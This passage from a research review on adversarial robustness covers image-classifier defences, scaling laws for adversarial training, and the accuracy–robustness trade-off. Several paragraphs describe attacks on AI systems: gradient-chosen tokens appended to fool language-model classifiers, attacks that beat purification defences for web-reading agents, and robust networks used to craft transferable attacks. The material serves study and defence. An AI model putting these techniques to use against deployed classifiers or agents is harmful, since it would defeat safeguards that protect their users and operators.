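No outside group appears to have published an adaptive evaluation. Such a test would probably need more than 20 draws, since Zhang and colleagues saw gains continue up to about 100 draws on the multi-resolution ensemble, and Talluri proposes at least 50. An earlier defence inspired by neural oscillation gives another reason for caution. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) attributes that defence's robustness to gradients too steep for an attack to use, although its spiking neurons work quite differently.

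### Robustness as architecture

Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, make the general case for building robustness into a network's design instead of teaching it through training. They work with networks that score the quality of photographs, where the attacker tries to raise the score. They insert a block with a roughly orthogonal convolution, then prune and fine-tune the network. The design does not limit the sensitivity of the other layers, so it provides no certificate of robustness.

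In its best position, the block left the correlation with human ratings almost unchanged, at 0.923 compared with 0.926, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.855. With the block, the attack still raised scores by 0.289, compared with 0.409 without a defence. Against the adversarially trained network, the attack instead lowered scores by 0.209. The block did slightly better on a second measure of robustness. In two of the three earlier positions tried, the block made the network easier to attack. The results are mixed even on this task, and they provide little evidence about classifiers.

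### How much evidence a new defence needs

When PGD fails against an ordinary deterministic network, the most likely explanations are that the network is robust or that the search was too short. Against a defence with randomness and many internal steps, PGD may also fail because it used too few random samples, because the gradient was inaccurate, or because a component hides the useful direction. Each of these failures inflates the reported robustness. The designer has to rule them all out, and a standard attack suite cannot do that alone. The same problem affects defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), compressing the image gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defence, but 8.3% against one who knew about it.

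Still, the failure of earlier defences is not an argument against a particular new mechanism. Zhang and colleagues, who broke the multi-resolution defence, note that adversarial training and fast adversarial training both revived ideas that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. They ask for strong evidence for new defences but don't rule any out.

Some of the broken defences also kept part of their robustness. DiffPure's accuracy under attack is 46% at the usual perturbation budget, far above an undefended classifier's zero and roughly level with Mądry and colleagues' original network.

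The oscillatory network scored 76.81% with its randomness switched off, about the same as with it on, so random gradients are unlikely to explain the result. DiffPure had no such evidence in its favour. The version without randomness also makes the claim easier to check, because an attacker would have no random draws to average and only nine updates to backpropagate through, and could run all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Habibi and colleagues do not report running all four on this version.

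## Scaling laws and direct comparisons of data with architecture

Defences without adversarial training have mostly done badly when other researchers tested them, so the debate over data and architecture is largely about how to improve adversarially trained networks. Most papers change only one of the two. A few vary both, and some published results differ in little besides the data or the network.

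### A formula for the loss under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from three diffusion-type generators at seven quality settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million images (at most 30 million for three of the settings). Each network saw almost every image only once, so larger sets gave it more new images.

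The researchers attacked the test images with forty-step PGD and fitted a formula to the TRADES loss:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, while E depends on neither. A higher FID, meaning poorer images, raises E and lowers B, so scaling can't remove as much of the loss and each extra image reduces the loss less.

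Bartoldson and colleagues estimated five of the constants from 40 runs on the best images, and the two FID exponents from runs on three other image sets. The formula then predicted the loss on two further sets well. The fit was poor when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54. They therefore built a second, more complicated formula that covers all seven settings and led to similar conclusions.

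They also found that accuracy under this attack is close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. AutoAttack results tend to be about a point lower. Take a WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65. The three terms are about 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which gives a loss of 0.733 and an accuracy of 70.8%. From that starting point, the formula predicts these gains:

| Change | Predicted gain in accuracy |
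|---|---|
| Twice as many weights | 0.7 points |
| Twice as many images | 1.2 points |
| Half the FID | 1.5 points |

Either of the first two changes doubles the training compute. E accounts for more than three quarters of the loss, and neither change affects it.

### Better images move compute towards data

Adversarially training a WideResNet takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The usual factor for language models is 6. The factor is much larger here because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image and because every training step includes an attack. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to train on fewer images.

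Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the combination of network size and dataset size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. With the worst images, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.27. With images at an FID of 1.76, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43. Given ten times the compute, the network should therefore be 5.4 times as large and the dataset 1.9 times as large with the worst images, compared with 3.6 and 2.7 times with the better ones. Poor images stop being useful early, so extra compute is better used on a larger network. The formula also gives a best network size almost twice as large at an FID of 6.79 as at 1.65 for the same compute.

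By this standard, the previous leader on CIFAR-10, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, which let them train on about 340 million images instead of 100 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one, and had almost the same clean accuracy (93.11% compared with 93.25%). A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

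The most robust network in the study was a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, plus some real ones, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, although the generators had learned from the real training set.

The WRN-82-8 result is not due to data alone, because the smaller network is also closer to the deep, narrow shape that Huang and colleagues found most robust. The formula, which includes the number of weights but not the network's shape, predicts a gain of only about half a point from the new split between weights and images. The actual gain was 0.9 points, and some of the difference may come from the deeper, narrower design or from slightly better images.

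### The predicted ceiling

With perfect images (an FID of 0), unlimited data and an unlimited network, only the constant 0.48 remains, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. The limit is about 84% with the best images in the study and about 76% at an FID of 6.79. Under the second formula, the limit for perfect images is about 87%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. 25,000 top-end graphics processors from 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform them. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billion times fewer. Under their formula, the 10³⁰ operations would go towards training a network with trillions of weights on tens of trillions of images.

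The exact exponent is unreliable because the formula is extrapolated a billionfold beyond its data, to a region where the curve is almost flat. A tiny error in the constant 0.48 therefore changes the answer by many orders of magnitude. If the second formula is right, no amount of compute would reach 90%. It is safer to conclude that enlarging WideResNets and their datasets under the present recipe will not bring them to human level. Both formulas describe one family of networks, one training loss and one dataset, and a better design could have different constants.

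### Attacked images that people misread

The ceiling might reflect a weakness of the networks, or some attacked images might no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. OpenAI's GPT-4, which can interpret images, also classified the attacked images.

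The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. If they had also been right on all 7,371 other images, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images don't clearly show anything. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

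These numbers are rough. Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative sample, and GPT-4 was a weak judge, with 44% of its answers right. But its vote could only make an image count as valid, so leaving it out would not have lowered the number of invalid images. The assumption about the other 7,371 images overstates the human judges' accuracy. The human judges also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, so about three or four of the ten missing points were not caused by the attack.

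The agreement between the human figure and the formula may also be partly luck, because AutoAttack tailored these images to one network, and attacking a different network would have produced a different share of invalid images. The study shows that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a person sees in a picture this small, contrary to the benchmark's assumption, so a score of 100% is the wrong target for CIFAR-10. A weaker training attack can also change what a person sees, as the researchers showed with one ten-step PGD example, so some training images may have labels that no longer fit.

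### Changing one factor at a time

Published CIFAR-10 results also allow a more direct comparison. In this table, each of the next three rows changes the data for the same network, and the last three change the network. All the figures are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Network | Extra images | Epochs | Accuracy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 200 | 57.14% | Starting point |
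| WRN-70-16 | 1 million from DDPM | 800 | 64.20% | Images, but also training length, batch size and CutMix |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 66.11% | Number of images, but also training length |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 70.69% | Generator and number of images |
| WRN-70-16 as modified by Peng and colleagues | 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 71.07% | Architecture |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 71.31% | Architecture, but also optimiser and TRADES weight |
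| Huang and colleagues' RobustResNet | None | – | 61.1% | Architecture and training recipe, compared with the first row |

The apparent gain of 13.6 points from data, compared with less than one from architecture, also includes the effects of CutMix and a tenfold increase in training length. A WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix had already reached 60.07% without generated images, so the first million images added about four points rather than seven.

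The effects of training length and the number of images are hard to separate, because a short run cannot make full use of a large set. When Wang and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, using more than 1 million images helped little. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports only 63.03% for a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES for 400 epochs on 20 million images.

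The switch from DDPM to EDM images is the best-controlled data comparison. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points with half as many images, while the network, number of epochs and batch size stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues trained a smaller RobustResNet with CutMix and weight averaging. If they trained the RobustResNet that reached 61.1% the same way, the fair comparison is with the WRN-70-16 at 60.07%, and the gain from architecture is about one point rather than the apparent four.

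Results that Wang and colleagues list for shorter runs allow a fairer comparison of image quality with network size. Each of these networks trained for 400 epochs with 1 million generated images and the same batch size:

| Network | DDPM images | EDM images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 61.51% | 63.35% |
| WRN-70-16 | 63.74% | 65.54% |

The better generator adds 1.8 points to either network, and a network seven times as large adds 2.2 points with either generator. In this range, the two gains are additive and similar in size. Another group trained the networks in the DDPM column, so other details may differ between the columns.

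The effects of data and architecture are not additive for transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 without extra data and found it no more robust than large convolutional networks such as a WRN-34-10. Its proposed explanation was that transformers need more data or longer training, and the later results with 50 million generated images support this. Switching from a WideResNet to a transformer can therefore help or hurt robustness, depending on the data.

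### 320 networks and a very flat curve

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's size and activation function, the loss, the number of attack steps, the training length together with weight averaging, and whether the training set included 1 million images generated by a DDPM. They then trained a regression model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from these settings. The most useful predictors were the generated images, the loss and the number of weights.

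Accuracy varied widely with the loss function and weight averaging when training used no generated images. Adding generated images made those choices matter less and network size matter more. This fits the scaling formula, in which a larger network helps little when a shortage of data accounts for most of the loss.

In the study by Debenedetti and colleagues, the best accuracy at each level of compute grew only as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. On that curve, going from their best result of 60.14% to 70.69% would take at least tens of thousands of times as much compute. Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% earlier in 2023 by using more and better images, with about five times the compute of the study's largest run. The curve applies to an older training recipe, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that accuracy grows much faster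 with compute when the training set includes extra data.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for a WRN-70-16 with 1 million generated images. They used the same settings but got 59.92%, and could not find the cause despite carefully checking their code and settings. That gap of 3.7 points is larger than most of the architectural gains in the table above, so a one-point difference between two groups' networks may have little to do with their designs.

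### Pretrained networks and small datasets

Many practitioners have only a few thousand images and start from a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers this case with 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets. All the fine-tuning used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests used clean images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack under three norms.

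A ConvNeXt came first overall, and convolutional networks did best on every dataset. The paper's top entries include four versions of ConvNeXt fine-tuned in full with TRADES, which allow a comparison of size with pretraining data. These are average accuracies over all the datasets and tests:

| Network | Pretraining data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 52% |
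| ConvNeXt-tiny | Larger ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | 50% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 55% |
| ConvNeXt-base | Larger ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | 66% |

Increasing the network's size from about 28 million weights to nearly 90 million, with the same pretraining data, raised the average score by 16 points. Using different pretraining data changed the smaller network's average by at most five points. Part of the larger network's advantage comes from clean accuracy and common corruptions, which count towards the average, so the gain does not measure robustness to attack alone.

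The best pretrained network to start from also depends on how much fine-tuning is possible. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, networks with ordinary supervised pretraining performed best. With only five epochs, or when only the last layer could change, the top three networks had all been pretrained adversarially on ImageNet.

### Model size without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often a change to the picture turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The changes included colour shifts, semi-transparent geometric masks, added objects, and drawings in place of photographs.

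When each factor was considered separately, models with ten times as much training data had a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and models with ten times as many weights had one 13.4 points lower. But larger models are usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the reduction associated with data shrank to 0.5 points, while the reduction associated with size fell only to 12.5. Across the full range of the study, these reductions amount to about two points for data and 27 for size.

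Data quality mattered more than this suggests. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it. The formula includes the number of images but not how they were selected, so the benefit of selection does not show up as an effect of data.

The study has little bearing on the debate over adversarial training, though, because none of the 36 models had been trained that way and none of the changes targeted a particular network. Ordinary networks of any size have almost no accuracy under PGD, so the strong effect of size in this study may not hold there. Zimmerli and colleagues call for tests with gradient-based attacks.

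Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested targeted attacks on language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights into text classifiers. Their main attack uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (words or parts of words) to append to the text.

Without adversarial training, increasing a model's size did not reliably make it more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

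Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, but more compute in total. They were also more robust when the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

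Two later papers on language models also found that scale alone is not enough to make a model robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger models take more resources to attack but are not correspondingly harder to break. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at the time of use can greatly improve the robustness of models that handle both images and text, if training has prepared them to benefit from it.

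### The case for data

Supporters of the data-centric approach can point to the largest measured gains on a fixed network. In the one-factor table, a better generator added 4.6 points to a WRN-70-16, while redesigning the network added less than half a point. Generated images have also helped nearly every kind of network tried, including transformers and networks with certificates, so improving the images benefits many designs at once. Using generated images in training doesn't slow classification, whereas using a larger network does. Schmidt and colleagues' theory, in which robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, gives a reason to expect these gains.

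Part of the reply is that the better images came from a better model. EDM and DDPM were trained on the same 50,000 images, but EDM has a better generator design and sampling procedure. The gain counts as a data improvement only if we consider the classifier alone.

The scaling formula also predicts a limit to the gains from more images. Even an infinite supply of the best images in the study would lower the loss of the WRN-70-16 in the earlier example only from 0.733 to 0.625, an improvement of about eight points. Better images raise that limit, but an FID of 1.65 leaves little room for improvement, and even with perfect images, the limit for an infinitely large WideResNet is only about 90%.

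### The case for architecture

Supporters of the model-centric approach can argue that the limit is specific to WideResNets. The formula predicts about 68% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet with 85 million weights trained on 100 million images. ViT-B/2, with the same number of weights and training images, reached 71.31%. The formula underestimates the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 by about one percentage point, so the transformer's lead at equal size is probably nearer two points.

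At the top of the range, ViT-L/2 also beat the WRN-94-16 with fewer weights and with fewer, slightly worse generated images, so data does not explain everything. Since adding images and weights now helps so little, a design that changes the constants in the scaling laws may be the only practical way forward. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose results favour putting more resources into data, also call for better architectures and more efficient training.

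However, ViT-B/2's lead is small, and the transformers' different training settings may explain some of it. Part of the lead also comes from compute, because ViT-B/2 does at least 1.5 times as much computation per image as a WideResNet with the same number of weights. It leads only when trained with generated images.

Much of the other evidence for improving the model concerns size rather than design. The 16 points for ConvNeXt and the 27 points across the 36 vision models come from larger networks, and enlarging a network requires no new idea about architecture. On CIFAR-10, the gains from redesigning convolutional networks have mostly shrunk as training improved. Peng and colleagues' much larger gains on ImageNet are harder to dismiss, because researchers have not yet run a comparable experiment on that dataset with tens of millions of generated images.

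## What adversarial training costs and what it leaves exposed

The comparisons of data and architecture so far rank networks mainly by robust accuracy, nearly always against the kind of attack used in training. A network can rank well and still be a poor choice. Adversarial training needs about nine times the compute per training step, usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images, and protects much less against attacks that were not used in training.

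### Whether robustness must lower clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that clean and robust accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. Its example resembles the one behind Wu and colleagues' learned dataset. Each label is +1 or −1. The first input value equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. The other 3,072 values are each only weakly related to the label, with a mean of 0.054 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

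As in that example, a classifier that averages the weak values is almost always right on clean inputs and almost always wrong under attack. Here, moving each value by 0.108 is enough to cause this failure, because it turns every mean of +0.054 into −0.054. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

No classifier can have both near-perfect clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. The attack makes a +1 input with a correct first value look exactly like a clean −1 input with a wrong first value. Clean inputs with a wrong first value make up 5% of all clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. These matching inputs make up 95% of all attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The other 5% look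 like typical inputs of the wrong class and do not raise this limit. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

Tsipras and colleagues saw signs of the conflict in real images too. Adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but with more images the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs do not behave like this example. (This is not the group behind Data-centric Robust Learning.) They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart, while the usual attack moves an image by at most 0.031. MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet were similarly separated, as was SVHN once they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

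If classes are always this far apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by picking the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than 0.106 leaves it less than 0.106 from its own class and more than 0.106 from every other, so the answer stays the same. This threshold is over three times the usual budget. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move each weak value by the full distance between the class means.

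The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier. Building one would require knowing every image that could belong to each class. Distances between stored images also cannot show that the classes never come close. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack at 8/255 can make a horse look like a dog to people, so some real pictures probably lie near a boundary.

Yang and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but 83.51% of test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. They narrowed such gaps with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout also helped TRADES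 but slightly lowered the PGD accuracy of plain adversarial training.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. Later CIFAR-10 results fit this view. With 50 million generated images, Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 reached 95.76% clean accuracy, about what a WRN-28-10 achieves with ordinary training on the original images.

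The final layer may also contribute to the conflict. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares the usual final layer, which multiplies features by weights, with one that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the input's. The usual layer reacts more strongly to small changes in the features, which helps it separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. The paper proposes combining the two layers but acknowledges that the combination hides gradients, so the reported gains need independent testing.

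### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

Papers on robust networks rarely say how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* supplies that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. It found published figures for exactly the same architecture for 90 of them:

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same architecture (exact matches) |
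|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The last column best isolates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. The typical ordinary network in the first row is 96% accurate on these images, so losing 7.9 points roughly triples its errors.

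Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean rose from 62.56% for robust models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Yet the ten most robust models in each ranking still trail the best ordinary model by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

These comparisons use published figures from models trained with different recipes. About a quarter of the robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking used additional data, which can raise clean accuracy. The gaps might be larger if the matching ordinary networks had trained on the same data.

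### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recovers much of the lost accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one, without retraining either. It runs both on the same image and averages their class probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one. Before averaging, it assigns all of the ordinary network's probability to its top class.

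Suppose α is 0.6 and the image is a clean photograph of a dog. The robust network gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 40%, while the ordinary network gives "dog" 100%. The weighted averages are 30% for "cat" and 64% for "dog", so the combined answer is correct. Now suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the ordinary network gives "dog" 100%, while the robust network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%. The averages are 54% for "cat" and 43% for "dog", so the combined answer is still correct. When the ordinary network is certain of the wrong class, the robust network can override it only if its lead for the right class exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is two thirds here. This is impossible if α is below one half.

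The method depends on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many adversarially trained networks. They strengthen it by standardising the robust network's scores, pushing low scores towards zero, and raising the rest to a power. To find good values for this transformation's three settings and for α, they first attack a sample of images, which takes an hour or more on a graphics card. The search then takes about ten seconds on a laptop.

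On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues' method had clean accuracy 7.86 points higher and robust accuracy 0.87 points lower than the best single robust network at the time. Their CIFAR-10 version has 95.23% clean accuracy, the highest in the ℓ∞ ranking, according to *VanillaBench*.

The robustness still comes from adversarial training, and every image must pass through two networks. Giving all the probability to one class also removes the ordinary network's gradient, which could cause a standard attack to miss adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to get around this, so their figures are more trustworthy than a plain AutoAttack score would be.

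### Other norms, larger budgets and other changes

Training against attacks in one norm gives only partial protection against attacks in another. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, has 69.78% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The top model in RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking has the same architecture and reaches 87.28%. It also uses MeanSparse, but MeanSparse added less than two points in the ℓ∞ ranking, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of training attack.

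Protection also weakens quickly beyond the training budget. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet networks with Free-AT at 2/255. Under twenty-step PGD, their ResNet-50 kept 31.49% accuracy at that budget, 13.21% at 4/255 and 8.15% at 5/255. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255, and it kept 34.96% accuracy at that budget under the stronger AutoAttack, although their more thorough training explains part of the difference.

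An attacker may also make changes that no norm describes well. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including small spatial distortions, colour shifts and changes to an image's JPEG compression. Each type was run at 20 strengths, for 180 attacks per model.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy they could get by training against that attack, and multiplied by 100. If the best accuracy is 60% and the model reaches 30%, it scores 50. A model can have a good average score and still fail completely against one attack, so they also reported each model's lowest score.

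Average robustness had improved over time, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. This standard is harsh because one strong attack out of 180 is enough to give a model a poor worst-case result. Dai and colleagues also found that some trends from single-attack tests did not hold across the wider set, so a gain from better data or a better network under ℓ∞ may not extend to other attacks. Talluri later tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and reported a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness.

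### Uneven protection across classes

A network with 70% robust accuracy on ten equally common classes could have 90% on five of them and 50% on the rest. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies that found such differences between classes, in both clean and robust accuracy, specifically in adversarially trained networks. One of them tried to even out the accuracies by reweighting the classes in the loss, but overall performance fell.

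An attacker who can choose the input can concentrate on the weakest class, so average accuracy may overstate the protection. Yang and colleagues add that errors on a rare class barely affect overall accuracy, and suggest the stricter goal of high accuracy in every class. RobustBench's rankings use only the overall figures.

### Robust networks as tools for attackers

A robust network can also help someone attack other networks. Awad and colleagues took small networks from four families, each in a robust and an ordinary version, and used them to compute attacks on larger networks. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at 16/255 with a method called MIG. It averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and its attacks transfer well between types of network. These are the average accuracies of the target networks:

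| Network used to compute the attack | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks from robust networks did more damage to both robust and non-robust targets, and the effect was much larger on the robust ones. The same pattern appeared within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

To find out why, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels most affected each network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Many networks use an animal's overall shape, so an attack that disrupts the shape may fool them all. This explanation is plausible, but a few pictures are not enough to establish it.

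The attack budget was eight times the training budget, so the robust targets had little chance of withstanding it. But Mądry and colleagues had found a similar pattern with equal budgets in transfer tests on CIFAR-10, where attacks from a robust copy did much more damage than attacks from an ordinary one. Publishing robust models lets researchers check them but also gives attackers better models to transfer attacks from. Tests that transfer attacks only from ordinary networks will overstate a robust network's resistance.

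### Images that networks accept and people do not

Salvatore and colleagues looked beyond small changes to photographs and asked which images a network would accept as a cat at all. For each class, they studied the set of images to which the network gives a probability above 90%, which they call its perceptual manifold. They sampled the set in three steps:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
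2. Change its pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, keeping every value between 0 and 1.
3. Stop when the probability passes 90%.

They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. One measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the main directions of variation. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the third. The other uses the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for sets of very high dimension.

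| CIFAR-10 images in one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary WRN-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted images that varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. The pattern also held for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the images it matched to a string of random letters varied in as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

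Nearly all the sampled images look like noise to a person. The only exceptions came from the most robust networks, in classes with unusually low dimension. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced some recognisable deer, dogs and horses, classes with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Even for robust networks, the sampled images' main directions of variation matched those of natural images little better than chance.

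Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues take this as support for their view that high dimension causes adversarial examples. In their simplified model, the accepted images form an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50.

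The simplified model shows how dimension could matter, but it does not reproduce the vulnerability of real networks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by only about 1.74. Those networks did show much smaller distances when the dimension was high.

The correlation does not show which property causes the other. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension as a side effect of making networks robust, and none of the 18 networks was trained specifically for low dimension. A direct test would be to lower the dimension by other means and check whether robustness improves.

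The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. If tiny changes are enough to fool a network, the search stops close to its starting noise, and the samples stay spread over nearly all dimensions. The measured dimension is then partly another measure of how easily the network is fooled. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, because they typically assign only 60–70% confidence to ordinary test images they classify correctly.

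People recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures as well as in natural photographs, so human perception probably covers more than 20 dimensions. This limits the comparison with people, but the noise images are clear evidence of a mismatch, whatever the exact numbers.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested a different explanation by intervening directly on superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to "dog".

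Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. The results also suggested less superposition in more robust networks.

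If this explanation also holds for large networks, it would account for some of the lost clean accuracy. A network can store more features when they overlap, so a robust network of the same size, with less overlap, would store fewer.
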